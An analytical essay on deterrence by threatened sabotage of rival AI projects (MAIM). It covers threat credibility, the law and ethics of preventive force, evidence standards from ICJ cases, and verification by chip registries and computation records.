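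Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the target could deter the sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might risk nuclear war even by hacking an American AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American policy to show that a vague threat can work. Both arguments may be right, but if vague nuclear threats protect the American power grid, they may also protect American data centres and the power stations that supply them. The policy would then count against MAIM.

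A state can make its threat more believable by threatening a milder response. Suppose the rival in the starting case would almost certainly answer a flag with covert hacking (a = 0.9). L then has to be only about 1.7 times G. But the loss from hacking that delays the developer by a few months is far smaller than that, at least for a government that expects superintelligence to bring it dominance.

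Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the related objection that the threat of a MAIM attack adds little, because a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or is attacked. The inequality supports this objection. Since a(h − f) cannot be more than 1, a strike that took away only what the state would have gained from the dangerous run could never deter it.

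Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The threat would make especially risky methods, such as a recursion, less attractive than safer ones, and would force the state to spend money on protection instead of research. That is plausible, but slowing a rival is a more modest aim than deterring it.

David Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay he wrote in his own name for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to an earlier one if they discover sabotage. He thinks sabotage would probably only delay a project, and that a state wanting to impose a large enough loss would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI. That would raise L but also the danger of escalation, which gives the developer another reason to doubt the threat.

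Abecassis also describes two tabletop exercises, role-playing games about a race to superintelligence, in which the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other covertly and carried on at a slower pace. He had not yet seen even missile strikes stop AI development in a game. He admits that the sample is small, and players in a game have much less to lose than governments do.

A state may also have a reputation for empty threats. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might mistake a real one for a bluff.

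### Whether compliance would bring safety

In the starting case, a government that chooses the harmless run still faces a 4.5% chance of a strike (0.3 × 0.15). If half of all harmless runs set off an alarm, that chance rises to 15%.

A government may also think that its rival wants to attack for other reasons. If it puts the chance of that at 50%, the government's choice of run affects whether it is attacked in only the other half of cases. The threat is then half as effective, and L has to exceed about 10G instead of 5G. The government may also hope that the dangerous model would protect it from the attack it fears, which raises G. The more hostile the rival looks, the more the government then wants to build the model.

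Past cases give governments little reason to believe that complying will keep them safe. Iraq let inspectors in and was invaded four months later. Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said at the time that the disarmament deal had been a trick to leave Libya open to attack. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva. The attackers had other reasons in each case, and American officials would say that neither Iraq nor Iran had really complied. But a government deciding whether to give up a powerful weapon will look mainly at what happened to these countries.

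With AI, the state making the threat may also be a competitor that could build the same system after the threatened developer stops. Delaney thinks that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown, which would make stopping more acceptable to the United States.

The threatening state wants assurance too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think preventive war is especially plausible when a state cannot credibly promise that it won't use AGI to dominate others. Such promises are hard to make convincing because a state with decisive superiority would face little pressure to keep them. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI's specifications that forbids the AI to help overthrow foreign governments and requires it to block any successor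 without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit, and a foreign government would also need a way to check that the AI followed the rule.

### Hiding, bluffing and rushing

If a threat depends on doubtful evidence, the threatened state can weaken the threat by making the evidence less reliable. It can hide a project, which lowers h, or make harmless runs look suspicious, which raises f. Raising f weakens deterrence as much as lowering h by the same amount. However, a government that surrounds ordinary data centres with soldiers makes a strike on one of them more likely. It might accept that risk to hide one important site among many decoys, or to make a third country think it is stronger than it is, which was one of Saddam Hussein's reasons for leaving doubt about whether he had weapons of mass destruction.

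States can also direct suspicion at someone else. American officials said Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in its cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. Baliga and colleagues cite this case, and their model shows that when one country becomes more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion and grow bolder. Misattribution matters less for big training runs than for hacking, because a large data centre has a fixed location and usually a known owner, but it could matter for a run on rented chips in a third country.

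The threatening state also has reasons to bluff. If its rival believes that it reads every message in the laboratory, h is high even if it reads none. But the rival can test the claim by committing a small violation and waiting for a response. If none comes, the rival will believe the next claim less, even if the threatening state saw the violation and held back only because it thought the violation too small to justify a strike.

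Rushing works because detection takes time. If an intelligence service has a 40% chance each month of discovering a dangerous run, it has a 78% chance over three months (1 − 0.6³), but only a 40% chance if the developer finishes in one month. With a = 0.3 and f = 0.15, L would then have to exceed about 13G. The developer might finish sooner by skipping safety tests, so a threat meant to prevent an accident could make one more likely.

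In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees a further reason to hurry. He thinks a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck it could prevent the strike altogether and so nullify its rival's threat.

Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states know little about one another's progress. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is itself a danger because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's case also depends on the race being open, and a state that expects sabotage has good reason to keep its progress secret.

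### The dispute over MAIM

Rehman and colleagues think MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other's AI development with something close to paranoia, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come. Mazarr still holds this view. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war, and he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small steps.

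Hendrycks and Khoja argue that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives frightened governments a way to tell each other what they fear. Even if they are right, a threat based on poor visibility may not deter. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that chips and buildings are poor proxies for progress, which is also a reason to think that h is low and f is high.

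Abecassis finds the original proposal circular. It relies on the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. But until inspections begin, the threatening state cannot reliably tell when its rival has crossed the line, so the rival has less reason to take the threat seriously and accept inspections. He suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. That would help because a state would have to judge only whether a site was too large. He acknowledges that it would also delay some of the benefits of AI, and it would give rivals more to object to.

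Critics also say that MAIM has no clear line to enforce. Wildeford and Delaney contrast the gradual advance of an AI project with a nuclear missile launch, which everyone can see and understand. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that people obey vague rules all the time, including laws that require them to behave "reasonably". Delaney, though he co-wrote the criticism, gives a good example that supports this answer. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never shot aircraft down.

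These examples apply a vague rule to a fairly clear event. NATO can see where the aircraft is, and a court usually hears from both sides before it decides what was reasonable. With a training run, both the rule and the facts would be in dispute. A cautious government might respond by staying well within the limits of the rule, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. A less cautious one might conclude that it could not tell how to avoid the threatened response, and see no point in trying.

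Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on escalation in small steps. If a state has misjudged its rival's tolerance, it learns from a limited act of sabotage that it has crossed a line, and both sides can still negotiate. Delaney and Abecassis agree that gradual escalation could help show that a threat is serious. Responding gradually to a false alarm would also do much less harm than launching an immediate missile strike.

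A warning has to be recognised as one. Covert sabotage of a training run can look like ordinary failure. When the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking Iran's centrifuges, Iran at first blamed faulty parts and incompetence. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require the victim to know who attacked it, since the risk of losing a project deters by itself. The risk may deter, but a government that does not know who sabotaged its project, or why, cannot tell what it is supposed to stop doing. To make the message clear, the saboteur would have to admit the attack, at least in private, and then face the retaliation that secrecy was meant to avoid. Small steps also give the developer time to copy its model and move its chips.

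### Whether hardening a project reveals intent

Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined rival would reveal itself by hardening its project and refusing to negotiate even after limited sabotage.

Hardening a site is good evidence of danger only if dangerous projects are much more likely to do it than harmless ones. Suppose 5% of large projects are dangerous, and that 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones harden their sites. A hardened project then has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. If the threat of sabotage raises the share of harmless projects that harden to 80%, that chance falls to less than 6%, barely above the 5% for large projects in general.

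There are good reasons to expect owners of harmless projects to harden them. Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf in March 2026 gave every owner in a dangerous region a motive to protect its buildings, whatever it ran in them. Some researchers also recommend hardening as a way to keep the peace. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and to promise formally not to attack China's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making American AI more resilient to make attacking it less tempting, and say explicitly that their strategy is not for winning the race. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the 2025 collection, lists concealment, deception and hardening among the ordinary ways to deter a preventive attack.

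If the United States followed this advice, a Chinese analyst would see almost exactly what Hendrycks and Khoja describe as a sign of hostility. Wildeford and Delaney mention another American option that would look the same from outside. It would combine hardened sites, deliberate obscurity and a promise of massive retaliation, while keeping a decisive American victory possible.

Refusing to talk is stronger evidence of danger than hardening is. Suppose 80% of dangerous projects would both harden and refuse all negotiation, but only 20% of harmless ones would. Seeing both would then raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 17%, or from 50% to 80% if other evidence had already brought it to 50%. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a rival that has already ignored several warnings, so they could reasonably start above 5%. Even then, a government that has just suffered sabotage may refuse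 to talk because it does not want to look as though it is giving in.

The kind of protection also matters. Air defences and spare generators make a site harder to destroy but do not stop anyone from learning what it does. A state that installed them and still admitted foreign visitors would give its rivals little new reason for alarm. Tight computer security is harder to interpret. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might want American laboratories not to adopt the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what they are doing. But weaker security would also make models easier to steal, so even a harmless developer has a strong reason to adopt the highest level.

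### How Iraq affected later warnings

A government that threatens force usually needs support from its legislature, its public and its allies, and the threatened state can see whether the government has that support. The intelligence failure over Iraq made support harder to win, even when the evidence was much better.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, with a second vote before British forces took part. He admitted that nobody could be 100% certain who was responsible, and said that the Iraq episode had poisoned "the well of public opinion". The Commons rejected his motion by 285 votes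 to 272.

UN inspectors soon found clear evidence of sarin, though their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it. Iraq was only one reason for the defeat. Some members of parliament believed the intelligence but feared a wider war or did not see what a few missiles would achieve. Still, Cameron had to spend much of the debate explaining why this case was different from 2003.

The American threat still had some effect after the British vote, even though it was fairly unlikely to be carried out. President Barack Obama asked Congress for approval and looked likely to lose, but in September Syria accepted a Russian and American plan to give up its chemical weapons, perhaps because it could do so little to resist an American attack. Syria did not give up everything, and international investigators later held its government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017.

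The American warnings about Ukraine met similar doubts. From late 2021 American officials told allies, and then the public, that Russia was preparing a full-scale invasion. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were causing panic. French and German officials accepted that Russia had massed its troops but mostly doubted that it would launch such an invasion. When a State Department spokesman accused Russia in early February 2022 of planning a faked attack as a pretext, a reporter asked for evidence and reminded him of Iraq's supposed weapons. Two weeks later Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the UN Security Council that some people were recalling earlier intelligence failures, and said he had come "not to start a war, but to prevent one".

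Russia invaded on 24 February. Some of the doubters had reasons other than Iraq. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had thought an invasion would harm Russia too much for its leaders to choose it. They were right about the harm but wrong to think it would deter Russia's leaders. American analysts correctly predicted the invasion, but many of them wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

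The United States was not threatening to fight Russia over Ukraine, so the episode is better evidence about trust between allies than about the credibility of force. It also suggests that a government can earn back some trust by publishing evidence and being right. That would be much harder with a training run. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops, and the invasion confirmed the warning within weeks. A government that warned of a dangerous AI project and then sabotaged it might have no such proof, and its allies would have little reason to trust its next warning more.

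## What standard of evidence could justify force?

A government that sabotaged or bombed a foreign AI project would have to justify itself to its allies, its own public and perhaps a court. Lawyers have written far more about when a state may use force than about how sure it must be of the facts. Philosophers have argued more directly about whether a terrible enough danger allows a state to act on weaker evidence.

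### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself or another state "if an armed attack occurs". Because the Charter covers threats too, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could be unlawful even if nobody carried out an attack. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a state may not threaten force that it would be unlawful to use.

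Lawyers who think a state may strike before its enemy does usually start from the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed a steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later told Britain that it had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

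Scholars dispute whether this older right survived the Charter. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, reports that many legal scholars take Article 51 literally and reject even a strike against an imminent attack. He considers preventive war uncontroversially illegal. Dipert, another philosopher, thinks its illegality is also debatable, but most authorities agree with McMahan.

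A training run fails Webster's test by a wide margin. Its owner is not about to attack anyone, and a run that lasts weeks or months leaves time for deliberation. A state might answer that it would have no later chance to act, since the owner could copy the finished model anywhere. Some lawyers would give this argument weight. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a state judging imminence should consider how likely and how damaging an attack would be, and whether it would have another chance to prevent it. But he was writing about planned attacks, mainly by terrorist groups. A government could be right that a training run is dangerous without knowing of any planned attack.

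Covert sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to missiles, is harder to classify. Hacking that wrecked a power plant would probably count as a use of force. Quietly spoiling a training run's results might not, though the victim could still call it unlawful interference. A state may respond to another state's unlawful act with non-violent measures that would otherwise be unlawful. But no treaty forbids building a superintelligence, so a saboteur could not justify its actions by proving such a breach.

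### The American strategy of 2002 and the UN's answer

The Bush administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 acknowledged that lawyers had often justified striking first only against an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilisation of forces. It proposed to "adapt" this requirement to enemies who could hide their weapons and strike without warning. The greater the threat, it argued, the stronger the case for acting early, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". That autumn, according to The American Conservative's *The U.S. Should Reject Preventive War*, Bush said America could not wait for final proof that might come as a mushroom cloud.

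McMahan argues that the administration was claiming a right to preventive war under the less controversial name of pre-emption. But some academics defend the idea. *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum* (Posner and Sykes, 2005) models decisions to use force against "rogue" states and concludes that widening the self-defence exception may be right under certain conditions.

A panel of senior officials and diplomats appointed by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan accepted in December 2004 that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent, nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. If the danger was more distant, the panel thought a state with good evidence should take the matter to the Security Council, which could authorise force. It rejected letting states decide alone in such cases as too dangerous, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

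The 2002 US National Security Strategy could be extended to cover a training run, since software is easy to hide and the harm could be enormous. But the strategy addresses uncertainty about when and where an enemy will attack, whereas a government watching a training run would be unsure whether anyone would attack at all. The 2004 UN High-level Panel's alternative, asking the Security Council to authorize force, would not help much either. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so neither could get the Council's permission to strike the other.

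### What the International Court has accepted as proof

The ICJ has never ruled on a preventive strike of this kind, but it has decided cases about whether a state had suffered an attack. In 1986 it rejected the American claim that the United States had used force against Nicaragua to defend El Salvador and Nicaragua's other neighbours. The court said it needed "convincing evidence" of the facts behind such a claim.

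The *Oil Platforms* case was closer to an intelligence dispute. American warships attacked three Iranian oil complexes in October 1987 and April 1988 (Ochoa-Ruiz and Salamanca-Aguado, 2018, *The Contribution of the ICJ Judgment of 6 November 2003*). The United States said it was responding to a missile that had hit a tanker and a mine that had damaged one of its warships. In 2003 the court held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible and had not done so. Serial numbers on other mines nearby matched those on known Iranian mines, but the court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court still rejected Iran's claim, on other grounds.

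Judge Rosalyn Higgins (2003) complained in a separate opinion that the court had never explained what standard of proof the United States had to meet. Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, describes four standards that international courts have used:

| Standard | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| Prima facie | It points towards the claim |
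| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false |
| Clear and convincing | The claim is substantially more likely true than false |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | The claim is virtually indisputable |

He infers that the court applied the "clear and convincing" standard in both cases, though it never said so. In his view, a 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in the Congo made the standard unclear again. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof*, a 2022 article, still describes the court's approach as highly flexible.

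A single flag from the hypothetical intelligence service makes a run 22% likely to be dangerous, which would not meet even the balance of probabilities. Two independent flags raise the figure to 60%, which would meet that standard but probably not "clear and convincing" evidence.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the ICJ said that a victim state could rely more on circumstantial evidence when the direct evidence lay inside another state's territory. But the facts had to lead logically to a single conclusion. Most outward signs of a dangerous training run fail that test, because guards, secrecy and spare chips all have ordinary explanations.

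In all of these cases, a missile or mine had already hit a ship, and the judges had to decide who was responsible. A court judging a strike on an unfinished model would have no such event to examine. It could ask for convincing evidence of the run's size and purpose, but the model's danger would still be a forecast.

### Whether an honest mistake excuses a state

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the crew mistook the plane for an incoming missile. Marko Milanovic, a scholar of international law, examined whether a state that makes such a mistake honestly and reasonably has still broken the law. RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) sets out possible rules. The law might excuse any honest mistake,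 only honest mistakes that are also reasonable, or no mistakes at all.

The *Oil Platforms* judgment leans towards the strict view, since the ICJ said the test of whether force was necessary is objective and leaves no room for discretion. States have been less clear. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. The United States later agreed to compensate the victims' families without admitting it had broken the law. Regojo Montero, in a student thesis on Flight PS752, proposes a compromise in which a reasonable mistake reduces what a state owes.

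Even the most forgiving rule would do little for a state that attacked a training run on a mistaken belief, because a mistake can excuse an attack only if the attack would have been lawful had the belief been true. Iran's crew would have been entitled to shoot down a real missile. But under present law, a state that correctly detected a rival's bid for superintelligence would have no right to strike, since it would not have suffered an armed attack.

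Analysts might be right about all the existing facts, including every chip and message, and still wrongly predict what the finished model could do or what its owner would decide to do with it.

If courts began to excuse reasonable mistakes about training runs, they would have to ask how hard the government had tried to check. Omissions like the CIA's refusal in 2002 to look up the specifications of an Italian rocket should count against a government.

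### Right on the evidence, wrong on the facts

Lawyers' uncertainty about mistakes reflects an older question in ethics. In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, McMahan uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between acts justified by the facts and acts justified by the available evidence. If a government has excellent reasons to think that a rival's run will produce a dangerous system, disables the run and then learns that it was harmless, the evidence justified the attack but the facts did not. If a government bombed a data centre on a hunch and happened to destroy a real danger, only the facts would justify the attack.

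Leaders can act only on the evidence they have, so it would be unfair to blame them for facts that nobody could have known. But the people they hurt by mistake still have a complaint. McMahan thinks evidence alone can protect someone from blame without taking away other people's right to resist. If he is correct, a rival could rightly defend a harmless data centre, even against an attacker who acted in good faith. Some philosophers disagree with him.

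He also points out that someone can owe compensation even for a fully justified act. Someone who steals insulin to save a stranger in a diabetic coma does the right thing but still owes the owner for the insulin. By the same reasoning, a state that sabotaged a training run might have to pay for the damage even if it had been right about the danger.

### The argument that a greater danger needs less proof

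The 2002 strategy relied on an argument that advocates of striking AI projects could also use:

1. A state may use force to protect people from a grave and unjust harm if nothing milder would work.
2. The force is proportionate if the harm that the state can expect to prevent is greater than the harm it will cause.
3. Expected harm depends on how bad a danger is as well as how probable it is, so a worse danger can justify force at a lower probability.
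4. A rival's superintelligence could bring conquest or human extinction, which would be worse than the effects of almost any strike.
5. A state may therefore attack an AI project that is probably harmless.

This is a moral version of the threshold calculation, p > K/(qD). The arithmetic is sound, and most people accept the same reasoning when a city evacuates before a hurricane that may miss it. But as with that calculation, the conclusion does not follow if a strike could itself cause a comparable disaster.

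The argument also leaves out the quality of the evidence behind a probability. An estimate of 5% might come from a year of spying that turned up one troubling document, or from analysts who knew almost nothing and guessed from AI projects in general. In the second case, the government could easily learn more, so it has a weaker claim that nothing milder than force would work.

Courts tend to reason in the opposite direction. Judge Higgins, whom Green quotes, said that "the graver the charge the more confidence there must be" in the evidence. Judges worry about condemning a state for something it did not do, while the 2002 strategy addresses the danger of ignoring a coming attack. Both mistakes would be grave if a state were accused of building a dangerous superintelligence. A government that considers only the danger of doing nothing will always find a reason to lower its standard of evidence.

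### The people at the data centre

The argument from expected harm does not account for who would suffer from the strike. McMahan distinguishes two justifications for killing. A person is *liable* to attack if, through his own actions, he has lost his right not to be attacked. Someone who is wrongly trying to kill you is liable if you have no other way to stop him. If a person is not liable, killing him can be justified only by *necessity*, when it prevents a much greater evil. He then keeps his right not to be attacked, and the killing wrongs him even if it is justified.

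The requirement of necessity is hard for a preventive war to meet. The deaths such a war would cause are nearly certain, while those it would prevent are speculative, so McMahan thinks only a near-apocalyptic danger could justify one. People who fear superintelligence believe it poses such a danger. Their case might meet his test, but only if the probability of catastrophe were high enough and a strike would reduce it.

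Liability depends on what people have done. In his earlier essay, McMahan imagines a five-year-old whose genes make him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer. Perhaps society may keep him away from others, but he has committed no offence, and locking him up would wrong him. Attacking a training run mainly because similar runs are often dangerous would be open to the same objection, since the engineers working on this one may have done nothing wrong.

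Evidence of a plan does more to justify force. In another of McMahan's cases, you are about to be temporarily paralysed, an enemy has worked out in his diary how to kill you while you are, and the police will not help. McMahan thinks you could justifiably kill him first, because he has begun to carry out a crime. A document showing that a government meant to use its AI to disarm a rival would resemble the diary, and would count for much more than a satellite photograph, even if both led analysts to the same probability.

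The case is less clear for developers who intend no harm but might lose control of their system. McMahan describes a careful driver whose car swerves towards a pedestrian through no fault of hers. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may kill her if that is the only way to survive, because she chose an activity she knew carried a small risk. A developer who starts an intelligence recursion also knowingly puts others at risk. But the driver's car is already out of control, while the danger from a training run may never arise. Whatever one concludes about the developers, the guards and cleaners on the site did not choose to create this risk, and neither did the patients of a hospital whose records are stored there.

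McMahan considers Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor a strong candidate for a justified preventive strike, partly because he believes it caused no casualties, but ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. He is still right that a strike is much easier to justify if it hurts nobody. It would make sense to require more proof for a missile attack on an occupied building than for reversible sabotage that only delayed a run, especially if the saboteur was ready to pay compensation.

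A government that deliberately makes a harmless site look dangerous has less right to complain when a rival believes it. McMahan discusses an actor who pretends to be a murderer as a prank and frightens his victim into shooting him. Although the actor caused the mistake, McMahan finds it hard to accept that the actor had lost his right to life. Staff at a decoy data centre would have a stronger complaint than the actor, because the deception would not have been their idea.

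### A rule for one state is a rule for all

The Bush administration accused Iraq of having weapons of mass destruction, a recent history of aggressive war and a habit of making threats. McMahan notes that critics immediately said the same of the United States, yet nobody in Washington thought Iraq had a right to attack it. A rule that allowed strikes on AI projects would likewise apply to American ones. American companies lead the field, so if the rule let the runner-up attack the leader, it would, for now, mainly permit attacks on the United States.

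Such a rule could also create dangers. In his 2004 article *Preventive War*, the philosopher David Luban warned that if states may attack on the basis of their own risk calculations, each becomes a potential threat to the other, and the rule then permits both to attack. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that where states generally do not strike first, each can safely wait, and waiting becomes safer still because each knows the others can wait too. Once striking first is acceptable, every state has reason to fear that hesitation will be fatal. Shue makes an exception for terrorists who would attack whatever anyone else did. That exception does not cover the United States and China, because each adjusts its behaviour to what it expects from the other.

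Luban rejects a general right to preventive war but would allow a narrow one, against a state with a violent ideology, a record of violence and a growing capacity to act on that ideology. He excludes dangers that do not arise from the target's deliberate acts, because including them would justify too many wars. His version could cover a bid for domination by a sufficiently violent government, but not the fear that a developer might accidentally lose control of its AI.

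### Letting someone else judge

Under MAIM, the accuser decides whether its own accusation is true. McMahan doubts that any state can do this fairly, because most people believe that the threats they face are unjust and that those they pose are not. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose a way for others to check the accusation. Before attacking, a state would have to present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to an impartial review after the attack. It would face penalties if the reviewers found its claims false or its force excessive, and states that had blocked a justified attack could face penalties too. The attacker could put money in escrow beforehand so that it could not refuse to pay. If the Council blocked an attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies that would apply similar checks.

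Article 51 already requires states to report acts of self-defence to the Council, but each state writes its own report and faces no penalty if the report turns out to be false. Buchanan and Keohane would have others review the state's claims and would penalize the state if they proved false. They also suggest that the Council agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that no member can veto them. They thought the failure to find weapons in Iraq had strengthened the case for such checks.

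*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to the proposal in the same journal, objects that a fair procedure does not show that the target has done anything to make itself morally liable to attack.

Outside review of the evidence would face severe practical difficulties with AI. Presenting the evidence before a strike would warn the developer, who could copy the model's weights or move the project. No coalition of democracies could make China accept its verdict, and the United States has shown little interest in outside judges of its wars. Reviewers who arrived after a strike might learn from surviving records how large the run was and whether people were still directing the research, but they could not test a model that was never finished.

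Before any attack, a state could record on its own what it believed, how confident it was and which observations would change its mind. Others could then check whether it had described its evidence honestly. This record would not show whether the training run had been dangerous, but it would make it harder for officials to claim later that they had been more or less sure than they were.

### Whether a bid for superintelligence is an act of war

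Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description instead fits the state seeking total dominance. They argue that a bid for such dominance can count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it can be proportionate self-defence. They admit that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect attitudes to change and say that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

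Attitudes may change, and international law can change with them if enough states accept the new rule, but a forecast about future law does not make a strike lawful now. The Charter's test is whether there has been an armed attack, not whether a state has committed an "act of war".

The moral claim is stronger. A government that really was about to gain the power to destroy or subjugate everyone else would have given its rivals a serious reason to act. But before a state could apply this claim to a particular project, it would need to have established that:

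- the project aims at superintelligence and not at a better commercial model;
- it is likely to succeed before anyone else does;
- success would give its owner decisive power, even over states with nuclear weapons;
- the owner would use that power to dominate, or would lose control of the system;
- sabotage would prevent this, and nothing less would.

Spies with a good source inside the project might settle the first of these questions. Experts still dispute the third, and nobody can settle it by studying one data centre.

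Hendrycks and Khoja address the owner's intentions by arguing that rivals could never trust a promise of peaceful use. That reasonably describes how governments think, but a rival's distrust is not evidence that the owner means harm. If distrust were enough to establish a bid for dominance, any leading AI project would qualify, even one whose owners planned to share its benefits, and capability alone would justify an attack.

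The claim is most convincing against a state that has announced its aim, rejected negotiations and ignored earlier warnings. Such a state would have supplied much of the evidence itself. Intelligence services are more likely to face a large, secretive project whose purpose they have inferred, and there the claim is least convincing.

### Showing the proof without exposing its source

A government with good evidence might still be unable to share it. It could safely publish satellite pictures of a data centre, since private companies sell similar ones, but they would prove little about what the centre was for. An intercepted message or a report from an employee would be more persuasive, but publishing the message would show the rival which channel to close, and publishing the report could get the employee killed.

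President Ronald Reagan risked exposing an intelligence source in April 1986, when he justified air strikes on Libya by describing messages between Tripoli and Libya's mission in East Berlin about the bombing of a West Berlin nightclub. Libya and Iran had both bought cipher machines from a Swiss company that secretly belonged to the CIA, and Iran then reportedly grew suspicious of the machines.

Disclosing the evidence is particularly awkward before an attack, because it would warn the rival and prompt it to close the leak. Waiting until afterwards protects the operation, but by then the government has an obvious motive to exaggerate. After Powell's speech on Iraq, few foreign audiences would accept a recording and a government's assurance. The most convincing technical evidence of an intelligence recursion could also help other developers start one.

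Courts have not found a good way to handle secret evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain refused to hand over naval orders, citing secrecy. The International Court of Justice did not hold the refusal against Britain, but a court cannot treat a document it has never seen as proof.

A trusted person could read the secret evidence and publish only a conclusion. In *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*, Buchanan and Keohane suggest a similar role for drone strikes: an ombudsperson with broad authority to investigate possible abuses and make them public. For a strike on an AI project, this person would need the trust of allies and access to the attacker's most sensitive files. Even that access might not be enough. American analysts had almost 100 reports from the Iraqi informant Curveball, but they needed to question him to judge whether he was reliable.

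## Reducing the doubt through inspection, disclosure and direct contact

A government worried about a foreign training run would learn more from direct access than from photographs and stolen files. A rival can agree to grant some access, and strategists call such agreed checks verification. The United States and China have no verified agreement on AI, but researchers have worked out in some detail how one might work, and the two governments have begun to talk.

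### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry would list every advanced AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Inspectors could check the list against the chipmakers' sales records and ask to see chips chosen at random. If a state had secretly moved 2% of its registered chips elsewhere, an inspector who asked for 200 of them would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). Chips break and get replaced, so one missing chip would prove little, but the state would have to explain it.

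The sample can include only chips in the registry. A state could leave out chips that it had smuggled in before the registry began or made in a factory that inspectors never visited. No international registry exists.

Location checks could replace some of the visits. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes three milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look more distant, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the key and put it in a decoy near the server, or disconnect the chip and blame a fault.

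By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that checks a chip's location, which customers could choose to install. China is unlikely to trust it. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied building any. American officials would be just as wary of a location check from Huawei.

A registry would mainly make it harder to hide a site. Even a perfect registry would leave much of the doubt about the size of a run, because it would not show how long the run lasted or how much of the site it used.

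### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors inside a data centre could check how the chips are connected. A large training run needs very fast links among thousands of chips, whereas a service for customers usually needs fast links only within small groups. An agreement could therefore forbid fast links among larger groups at sites that a state declares to be commercial. This would rule out most big training runs there, but not AI systems doing AI research, much of which needs only small groups of chips.

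Records of the computation would show more. One method has four steps:

1. During the run, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, along with the data and settings it used since the last save.
2. At each save it gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the files. This short code reveals nothing useful about the files, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. Inspectors later pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat them on a computer that both sides trust.
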